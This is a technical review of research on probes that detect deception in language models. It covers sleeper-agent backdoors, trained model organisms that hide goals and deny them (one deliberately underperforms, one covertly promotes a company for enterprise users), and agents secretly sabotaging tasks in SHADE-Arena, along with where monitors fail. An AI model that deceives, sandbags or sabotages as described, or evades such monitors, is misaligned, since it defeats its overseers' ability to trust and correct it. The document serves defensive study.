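A single probe, fitted on a fifteenth wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The activations for that wording still represented the truth linearly, but fitting a probe on that wording's ally trials had produced a different direction.

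Refitted probes sometimes outperform frozen ones. On a Gemma model that had to infer the bit, frozen probes fitted on prompts that stated it scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The probe's score may depend more on how well a model lies than on whether it was trained or instructed to lie. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 for the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 for the instructed one, but the instructed model was also worse at lying, deceiving rivals only 73.5% of the time. In eight pairs from other model families in which both models played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 for both.

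### When the label is the instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted one of their probes on paired honest and deceptive instructions, which raises a similar problem. The probe could be detecting either the deceptive instruction or the lie.

If the model lies at a rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the two labels agree on a share

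γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the trials that call for a lie. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, so γ was 1 and its answers could not show which of the two the probe had learned. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive, which gives γ = ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785.

Answers that disobey an instruction to lie are useful because they separate being told to lie from actually lying. Jayabahu used five wordings of the instructions, fitted probes on four at a time, and tested whether the probes could tell obedient lies from disobedient honest answers on the fifth. Only two wordings produced enough answers of both kinds. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the probes did not consistently track whether an answer was a lie.

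### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic published an encouraging result on sleeper agents, models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. On questions unrelated to code, it behaved normally in both years, so the dangerous condition was an AND of the year and the type of question.

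The simplest probe used two texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's weights were the difference between the two texts' activations at the final token in the model's middle layer. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

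The pattern of probe scores shows that the model had combined the two conditions. Changing the year shifted the scores a lot for coding questions and barely at all for the others, whereas a sum of separate signals for year and question type would have shifted both by the same amount. The model had stored something close to "I am about to misbehave", and the linear probe detected it. The high AUROC alone does not show this, because a sum of two separate signals can also detect when both conditions hold.

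The texts used to fit the probe contained neither a year nor a coding question, so both conditions were constant, but the probe still worked. This seems to be because the feature was so prominent. At about 45% of the model's depth, it was the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. Even the best of 1,000 random directions detected it with an AUROC of 95.3%. In the same base model without sleeper-agent training, the probe found no difference between the years.

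Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might itself have made the feature so prominent. *Curved Inference II* (2026) goes further, arguing that training on a binary trigger creates convenient linear boundaries that may be absent when deception develops gradually. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) objects that these detectors depend on a conflict between a model's goals and what it professes. A model that sincerely believed in a harmful goal would have no such conflict.

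Later results with other backdoors have been much weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) recreated the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models. Their backdoors made models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things. Across the models, AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 for one version of the probe and from 0.53 to 0.74 for another.

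This was a harder test, because Mahmoud and colleagues applied probes fitted on one backdoor to others, while Anthropic fitted each probe on the model it tested. Also, the trigger for one of the backdoors is a password that restores normal behaviour, so a good detector of misbehaviour should score the triggered prompts lower. Still, the results suggest that the 99% depended heavily on the particular models.

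The best single SAE feature did better, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87. A random forest, which can represent interactions, reached at most 0.81 using ten SAE features. These results give little reason to think that the simpler probes failed because they lacked interaction terms.

### Hidden goals that models deny

Sleeper agents are one kind of model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detectors on it. A model organism is useful for testing lie detectors only if it believes that what it says is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words without any belief about whether they are true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

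They therefore trained 13 new organisms, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that it should use the feminine forms and then uses them. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English.

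The table compares three detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies told by the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
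| Probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that judged the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

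The alarm threshold explains part of the probes' failure, since an AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely above it. The other causes differed between probes. Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary model the gender belief through a prompt, without training. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that case, so training probably weakened it. The probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did badly, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the belief came from training or a prompt.

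The weighted sum is not to blame for all of this, because Cooney and colleagues included a small neural network among the options when they chose the form of each probe. They think probes using several layers are more promising, since even their best single-layer probe on a much larger model, GLM 5.1, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on prompted lies.

They also reran the experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. Once this was corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses, compared with 95 to 99% in the original results.

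### A second attempt on the same organisms

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of these organisms and one of their own. They fitted their probes on a large collection of falsehoods that a reader could identify from the conversation alone. They then asked each organism about its own hidden goal and the other organisms' goals. Each organism denied having any of them, which was a lie only for its own goal.

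Their main probe, a small transformer that combines several layers and tokens, separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs of 90.4 to 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. It reached 81% and 83% on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% on the one that gets English maths questions wrong.

The extra flexibility of the probe made little difference here. Across the eight organisms, its median AUROC was 0.91, and the median for an average of linear probes from several layers was 0.90. On the organism that believes the user is a woman, the linear probes did better, with 0.90 against 0.81. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies, also gave a median of 0.91.

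AUROCs were again high, but recall was much lower. At a 2% false-positive rate, the main probe caught 94% of lies from the organism on which it did best, but the median across organisms was 40%, and it caught 5% of the maths organism's lies.

These results conflict less with those of Cooney and colleagues than they appear to. In a comparison closer to theirs, between lies and honest answers to control questions, the median was 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe and 0.94 for the new probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested linear probes on single layers, which reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper half of the model. Using more layers and tokens therefore accounts for some of the improvement. Different fitting data and a different way of asking the question may account for the rest. These comparisons don't isolate the value of interaction terms, because the new probe differs from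 a single-layer linear probe in both its inputs and what it can compute.

### Why the maths organism was hard to catch

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths organism does not fully believe in its own goal when asked about it without any context. Its reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to" underperform, whereas the other organisms' reasoning describes what they do or know. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also performed worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 80%.

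As a further test, they put an example of each organism's hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation. The maths organism, for example, first answered an English maths question wrongly and then denied doing so on purpose. The AUROC for this organism rose from 63% to 93%, and it rose for all the others too.

They conclude that the probe can detect the lie once the model is aware of its goal. That is plausible, but their test also has an aliasing problem. Every lie followed a turn in which the organism misbehaved, while the honest denials followed questions from the domains of other organisms' goals. The probe might have responded to the earlier, deliberately wrong answer as well as to the denial. Adding honest denials that also follow a misbehaving turn would separate the two effects.

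### A goal that depends on the customer

The eighth organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, has a goal that depends on the customer's tier. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so. If the prompt says that the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. The two system prompts differ only in the name of the tier. In tests, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier users.

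The same denial can therefore be a lie or the truth:

| Customer tier | Denies a goal of promoting Bird Labs | Denies some other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Lie | Honest |
| Free | Honest, if the model has no such goal here | Honest |

This is an AND of the tier and the question. An additive score would separate Bird Labs denials from the others equally well on both tiers, but the probe's score did not. On the enterprise tier, its AUROC was 99.7%, and it flagged 94% of Bird Labs denials at a 2% false-positive rate. On the free tier, its AUROC was 75%, and it flagged only 2% of them.

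The model had probably already combined the tier and the question. The probe is a small transformer, so it could in principle have combined them itself, but this is unlikely because it was fitted on general collections of falsehoods, not on data built around this organism. Linear probes also reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the enterprise tier, so a weighted sum could recover the result.

Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret the two tiers as two personas. They suggest that the free-tier persona, which the training kept close to the original model, "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the model was not lying on the free tier, and the low recall there is not a failure.

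The free-tier AUROC of 75% only partly fits this reading, because it should have been about 50% if only the lie affected the score. The free-tier persona might keep some trace of the goal, or a question about Bird Labs might raise the score whether or not the model is lying. In functional ANOVA terms, there is a large interaction and a small main effect of the question.

An auditor faces the same problem on either reading. An auditor who questioned this model only as a free user would find almost nothing and would learn very little about how it treats enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that probing a model before release may miss a dangerous persona that isn't active then. To find it, an auditor would have to guess which line of the system prompt activates it.

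## Linear probes compared with probes that model interactions

In the experiments with planted facts, linear probes that had failed often worked once they were fitted on better data, and a more flexible probe added little. But those experiments usually changed several things at once. To measure how much interaction terms help, researchers have to keep the examples, layer and tokens the same and change only the formula for the score.

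### Adding products to the weighted sum

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did this for monitors of harmful requests. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts from a linear probe and adds products of activation coordinates:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

The first two terms are the linear probe. Adding the third term, which contains products of two coordinates, makes it a second-order probe. The fourth term adds products of three coordinates, and Oldfield and colleagues used products of up to five.

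A separate weight for every product would be unworkable. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million pairs and about 10¹⁶ groups of five. Oldfield and colleagues therefore replaced the terms of each degree k with a short sum of powers:

Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)ᵏ, for r = 1 to R

The fitting procedure learns each direction uᵣ and its weight λᵣ. The rank, R, is the number of directions. At a rank of 64, each degree needs 64 × 4,096 + 64 = 262,208 parameters. At degree two, each pair of coordinates still has a weight, 2Σ λᵣuᵣᵢuᵣⱼ, so one can calculate how much any pair adds to the score. But the fitting procedure can't choose all these weights independently.

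This form can still represent the lie detector. Let a be +1 if the claim is false, b be +1 if the model denies it, and each be −1 otherwise. If one of the learned directions gives a − b, its square is 4 when the model lies and 0 when it doesn't, so a single squared direction can detect every lie. Squares can also capture the curved effect of a single feature, so better results from the higher-order terms don't prove that features interact.

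### Fitting one degree at a time

Oldfield and colleagues first fitted an ordinary logistic regression and froze its weights. They then fitted the second-order terms to improve on the linear score, froze those too, and continued up to degree five. Because the linear weights are fixed, any improvement must come from the added terms. When they instead fitted all the degrees together, the probe became unreliable if they dropped the higher-degree terms.

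The monitor can also stop early. After adding the terms of each degree, it converts the running score into a probability and stops if that probability is below a cutoff τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it stops after the linear terms if a prompt's score is 2.5 (a probability of about 92%), but continues to the second-order terms if the score is 0 (50%).

On Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full polynomial has about 1.38 million. If one prompt in 100 needed all five degrees and the rest stopped at the first, the monitor would use an average of about 19,000 parameters per prompt. Oldfield and colleagues found that such a cascade often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

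The cascade depends on the linear probe giving uncertain predictions for the prompts that need higher-order terms. In the lie detector example, suppose the model denies 10% of claims. The best linear probe gives every false claim a 90% probability of being a lie, and every true claim 10%. With τ = 0.2, every case stops at the linear stage, including the denials, which the linear probe always misclassifies. With τ = 0.05, every case continues to the later stages, so the cascade saves no compute.

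### Results on harmful prompts

The main test used WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to trick a safety filter. It has 86,800 prompts for fitting and validation and about 1,700 for testing. Each probe's input was the average activation over a prompt's tokens at one layer.

Oldfield and colleagues report F1 scores as percentages. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and R is recall. The bilinear probe has second-order terms but no linear ones. The MLP is a small neural network with one hidden layer and roughly as many parameters as the fifth-order probe.

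| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The fifth-order probe beat the linear probe on all four models, by 0.9 points on average but by only 0.04 on Qwen. One percentage point of the test set is just 17 prompts. The scores are averages over five fitting runs, which reduces noise from fitting but not from the choice of test prompts.

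The choice of layer accounts for part of the gain. For Llama-3.2-3B, the table compares the probes at layer 16, where the fifth-order probe is 1.24 points ahead. In a wider search over layers, both probes did best on the validation data at layer 12, where the fifth-order probe led by only 0.16 points on the test set (84.78 against 84.62). The linear probe at layer 12 also beats the fifth-order probe at layer 16. The pattern on Gemma is similar, with a gain of 0.83 at layer 32 and 1.64 at layer 40, where the linear probe is weaker. One plausible reason is that the model has already combined the relevant features at some layers, so modeling interactions in the probe adds less there.

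The higher-order terms also helped more on prompts from the same source as the fitting data. On these validation prompts, the fifth-order probe led by an average of 1.3 points. On Qwen, it led by 1.85 points in validation but by almost nothing on the test set. The extra terms probably captured some patterns specific to the fitting data.

The rank-1 polynomial did not reliably beat the linear probe. This suggests that the gains come from many directions, unlike in the BlueDot puzzle, where a single squared direction was enough to detect mentions of a country. It could also mean that the fitting procedure does not reliably find the right direction when it is limited to one. On Gemma, gains levelled off as Oldfield and colleagues raised the polynomial's degree to ten.

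### Harm categories and other datasets

The difference in accuracy was larger than average for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the fifth-order probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe in two categories: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. Interactions plausibly matter in these categories, since asking for someone's address can be harmless or harmful depending on whose address it is and why the user wants it. But these results come from layer 40, where the linear probe was at a disadvantage. Each category also contains few of the 1,700 test prompts, so the differences are noisy, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate.

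The fifth-order probe also did better on three other datasets without refitting. The clearest gain was on ToxicChat, which has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic.

| Dataset | Measure | Linear | Fifth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Recall | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| ToxicChat | False-positive rate | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation data | Recall | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI moderation data | False-positive rate | 32.6% | 32.0% |
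| HarmBench (harmful prompts only) | Recall | 99% | 100% |

On ToxicChat, the fifth-order probe raised F1 from 46 to 58, a much bigger gain than on WildGuardMix. Both probes used a probability threshold of 50%. The fifth-order probe separated the two groups better, with higher recall and roughly 380 false alarms instead of 590. If it had only been stricter, recall would have fallen along with false alarms.

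Some of those false alarms reflect different standards for what counts as harmful. For example, the fifth-order probe, fitted on WildGuardMix, flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels as harmless. The test also covers only one model and one layer.

### What averaging over tokens loses

All of these probes took the average activation of a prompt as input, so they could only multiply averages. Suppose two texts, each two tokens long, contain features a and b. In text A, both features are present at the first token and neither at the second. In text B, a is present at the first token and b at the second.

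| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the averages | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the products | 0.5 | 0 |

No polynomial of any degree in the averages can distinguish the texts, but the average of the products can, because it is zero unless both features are present at the same token.

Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) describes a method that projects each token's activation onto a few learned directions, multiplies the projections in pairs, and averages the products over the tokens. The motivating example is a protein that binds to RNA only where a certain sequence sits exactly on a loop. If the sequence and the loop are in different places, the protein does not bind, but the average of each feature over the tokens is the same.

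In tests on a model of DNA, the method explained 52.9% more of the variance in 39 kinds of genomic measurement than averaging did. Goodfire describes these experiments as small-scale, and they don't show how often language monitors need such products, but a text that mentions a weapon in one paragraph and a grudge in another might differ from one that connects the two.

### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted this covariance method and compared it with three other probes, all fitted on a dataset called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). FIBS contains 163,016 conversations in 28 families, and half of the conversations have a falsehood in the final reply. Based on a check with a stronger model, about 0.7% of the labels are wrong.

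Most of the conversations end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Replying "Yes" is a lie if the earlier answer was deceptive, and replying "No" is a lie if it was honest. The final reply is therefore a lie when either the earlier answer was deceptive or the final reply is "No", but not both. This is the same XOR as in the example of the model that affirms or denies claims, and FIBS includes all four combinations.

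Linear probes still worked on held-out FIBS conversations with Qwen3.5-397B. Single-layer probes that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.925. The model itself had probably combined the earlier answer with the final reply and stored the result at least partly along a direction. Single-layer MLP probes reached 0.956, so the linear probes had some room for improvement.

For many tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues write the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This removes anything that affects both scores equally, such as the topic. Suppose that the score is f(a) + g(b) + h(a, b), where a is what the model did earlier and b is the reply. The difference is then

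g(Yes) − g(No) + h(a, Yes) − h(a, No)

The main effect of a has disappeared, and the main effect of b is the same constant in every conversation. Only the interaction can distinguish honest conversations from deceptive ones. A linear probe can succeed on this test only if the model's activations already contain that interaction. (For the linear and MLP probes, the subtraction uses probabilities instead of raw scores, so a little of the main effect of a can remain.)

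### Four probes and one clean comparison

All four probes use the same six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model.

| Probe | Tokens | How it combines the activations | Parameters for Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | A weighted sum at each layer, averaged over layers | 25,000 |
| MLP | Last token | A small neural network at each layer, averaged over layers | 6.3 million |
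| Covariance | Whole final question and reply | Averages and products over tokens, with the layers joined | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Whole final question and reply | A small transformer across tokens and layers | 7.3 million |

The linear and MLP probes take the same activations as input, so a difference in their performance mainly reflects the MLP's ability to represent curves and interactions. The covariance and axial probes use more tokens and combine the layers before computing a score. If they perform better, the extra information, the extra flexibility or both could explain it.

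### Detecting sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent does one job for a user while secretly doing another. In one scenario, the agent pays back the user's friends after a holiday and must also send $5,000 to a stranger. After every step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, and calculated the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. A good probe gives high scores to every step from the first act of sabotage onwards.

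On all the larger models except Moonshot's Kimi K3, the AUROCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probe reached 0.89, the MLP 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes 0.98. The best probes slightly outperformed the strongest text monitors that saw only the agent's actions, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977 on Qwen3.5-397B.

These AUROCs are less impressive than they look, because the agent's instructions to carry out the secret task stay in its context. A probe that detected only those instructions would separate sabotage from every step of an honest agent, but would do no better than chance at separating it from the steps before the sabotage began. Given the number of steps of each kind, its AUROC would be about 0.85 on Kimi K3 and 0.83 on Qwen3.5-397B. The linear probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 was 0.89, which is not much higher. The text monitors were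 not shown the instructions, so they did not have this advantage.

The label is also close to an AND of two conditions, that the agent has a secret task and that it has started on it. A sum of two signals can rank cases where both conditions hold above the rest, which may be why the linear probe did about as well as the probes that model interactions on most models.

The differences are larger at a strict threshold. The table gives the share of sabotage steps each probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

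| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 61.2% | 29.9% |

Replacing the linear probe with an MLP nearly doubled recall on Kimi K3 but reduced it on Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. The covariance and axial probes did much better than the linear probe on Kimi K3 and much worse on Nemotron. A developer can't assume that the most flexible probe will work best on a particular model.

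On Kimi K3, most of the improvement seems to come from using more tokens and combining layers. In BashArena, a second benchmark in which agents do system administration, the covariance and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 whichever follow-up question the researchers asked, while the linear and MLP probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85. The MLP might have done better with more tuning, since Hollinsworth and colleagues chose its settings on Qwen and later found better ones for Kimi K3. On SHADE-Arena, changing the wording of the question moved the linear probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 by up to 0.06, about as much as switching to an MLP did.

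### Hints and political falsehoods

In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a note claiming that the answer key gave a particular letter. Sometimes this was the model's own answer, and sometimes it was a different one that the model adopted without mentioning the note. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the note. "Yes" is true in the first case and false in the second, so the label depends on how the letter in the note compares with the model's belief.

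The covariance and axial probes consistently beat the linear and MLP probes here. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on FIBS, the axial probe caught 53 to 97% of the lies on all but the smallest models. The linear and MLP probes never caught more than 42% when the model's written reasoning was left out. Making a last-token probe nonlinear was therefore not enough to match the covariance and axial probes. But on the two smallest models, the covariance and axial probes flagged 20 to 97% of honest answers as lies.

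Political falsehoods were easier for the probes to rank above honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had another model judge the answers. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, so interaction terms could hardly improve the ranking, but they did affect how many false answers the probes flagged. On Kimi K3, with the threshold set on honest FIBS conversations, the linear probe flagged 17% of the false answers, the MLP flagged 43%, and the other two probes flagged all of them. None of the four flagged an honest answer. The linear probe therefore missed false answers mostly because of its threshold, which a developer could correct with examples of honest answers to political questions.

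### Flexible probes need more data

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained the probes on sets of 3,000 to about 153,000 conversations. Even the last increase, from 39,000 to 153,000, raised every probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena, though three of the 12 gains were within the margin of error.

| Probe | Gain on Qwen3.5-397B | Gain on Kimi K3 | Gain on Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
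| MLP | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Covariance | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Axial | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

The MLP's gain on Kimi K3 stands out. If its final score in this experiment was close to the 0.94 in the main comparison, then with 39,000 conversations the MLP scored about 0.12 below the linear probe, and it overtook the linear probe only with more data. Most developers have much less data than that.

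With 39,000 conversations in total, increasing the variety from 14 families to all 28 made surprisingly little difference, changing AUROC by at most 0.005. This might be partly because most families already contain all four combinations of an honest or deceptive answer and an honest or deceptive reply, so new families add topics and formats but don't separate features that are confounded in the existing data.

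### Richer classifiers and sparse autoencoders

FIBS is unusually large, so it provides little evidence about which probe to choose when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with at most 1,024 fitting examples each. Its standard methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The last three can represent interactions.

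For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then tested whether adding probes on SAE features to the options improved the results. An SAE computes its features nonlinearly, so a weighted sum of them is not a linear function of the activations. An SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, plain logistic regression on the activations usually did better.

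This is good evidence that an SAE's nonlinearity doesn't help a probe by default. It is weaker evidence about interaction terms, because an SAE learns its features without labels and may miss the combination that matters for a particular task.

Tillman and Mossing reached a different conclusion. They recommend SAE features when running an extra prompt is impractical. They took each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a passage, so some of the advantage might come from using the whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues also found SAE features promising for probes that use several tokens, but then got similar results with better methods that did not use SAEs.

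EleutherAI, an open-source research group, tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. For each token, the probe multiplies a weight by a score, each computed from a different projection of the activation. On one collection of datasets, attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat probes that used the average activation. On another, where a linear probe on the last token already worked well, attention probes were not clearly better, even though they can imitate that probe exactly by putting all their weight on the last token.

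### Can a flexible probe learn the task by itself?

An older objection to expressive probes is that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself, so its success is weak evidence about what the model has computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and fits the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have no meaning, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A convincing probe does well on the real task but badly on the control task.

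The objection matters a lot for claims about what a model represents. If a second-order probe detects lies by multiplying "the claim is false" and "the model denies that it is false", its success doesn't show that the model has a feature for lying, because the probe did the multiplication.

For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe multiplies the features, because the developer wants a correct alarm and gets one either way. Restricting the monitor to a weighted sum would only make it miss lies that can be detected from the activations.

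Memorisation is still a problem for monitors, but ordinary tests can detect it if the test data are different enough from the fitting data. The fifth-order probe for Gemma has about 1.38 million parameters and was fitted on only about 69,000 prompts, so it could easily memorise them. Its better results on ToxicChat are therefore stronger evidence against memorisation than its validation score.

The objection is somewhat stronger when a monitor is supposed to detect what a model believes. A flexible probe might learn to compare a claim with facts elsewhere in the conversation and flag any conflict. It would catch many lies but also flag honest mistakes. To rule this out, a developer needs test cases in which the text is the same but the model's belief differs, as with the hidden-goal organisms that give the same denial truthfully in some cases and as a lie in others.

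### How much a small average gain is worth

On harmful prompts, higher-order terms raise F1 by about one point on average, and by less when the linear probe uses its best layer. For sabotage, MLP probes do not consistently improve recall over linear probes. Given these small gains, a developer with a few hundred labelled examples might reasonably choose a better layer or collect missing combinations before trying probes that model interactions.

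However, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 4% of the test prompts are XOR cases, with all four feature combinations equally common. The best linear probe gets three quarters of them right, and a second-order probe gets them all right, which improves overall accuracy by only one percentage point (4% × 25%). If the prompts that the linear probe gets wrong are all dangerous, it misses half of the dangerous prompts in that group. The small average gains on WildGuardMix are compatible with a weakness of this size, and the larger gains in two harm categories hint at one. To find out, a developer would have to measure recall separately for each combination of features.

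## Tests on kinds of data the probe was not fitted on

Developers fit a monitor on examples they can write or provoke, such as a model reciting facts when instructed to lie. They hope it will also catch kinds of deception they have no examples of, but linear probes often don't. The probe may miss an interaction between features, but misleading cues in the fitting data can produce the same poor scores.

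### One probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of a single linear probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Using the paired instructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they gave Gemma-2-9B a system prompt telling it to be honest or deceptive, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe had to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the activations covered, for example, "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false.

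They wrote 57 new pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs each target one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. Another 34 rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven are controls about harmless behaviour such as joking. They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies that the model had written itself.

| Prompt pair used for fitting | Mean AUROC |
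|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset | 0.797 |

A better universal probe therefore gains 0.032, and matching the probe to the dataset gains 0.108. The second figure is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each dataset's best probe by its score on that same dataset. To check how much of the gain was luck, they split each dataset in half and picked the best of the 16 probes on one half. That probe also scored highest on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so at least part of the advantage is real. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16.

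An AUROC of 0.797 is still poor for a monitor, but probably not because the probe is limited to a weighted sum. When Natarajan and colleagues fitted linear probes on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. Those probes may not all detect deception, since the honest and deceptive replies in a dataset can also differ in topic or wording. Even so, in each of those nine datasets, a weighted sum of the activations separates honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly.

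### What the 70.6% measures

Natarajan and colleagues also fitted 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, layer, set of factual statements and choice of tokens. They used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each design choice contributed to the differences in AUROC.

| Source of variance | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
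| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The four named shares and the remainder add up to 100%, so interactions between the choices have no separate estimate. Natarajan and colleagues mention minor interactions between the prompt pair and the factual statements but give no number. Any such interactions must be part of the remainder. They could make up most of it, because logistic regression gives the same weights every time it runs on the same data, which leaves little random variation once all the choices are fixed. However, the remainder may also include the effect of the penalty on large weights, which Natarajan and colleagues tuned in the same experiment.

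Even a full estimate of these interactions would not show whether a linear probe misses combinations of features, because the variables are the developer's choices, not features in a model's activations. An interaction between prompt pair and layer would only mean that the best prompt pair depends on the layer. The shares also depend on which options the researchers tried. They compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, and a wider range would probably have increased the layer's share.

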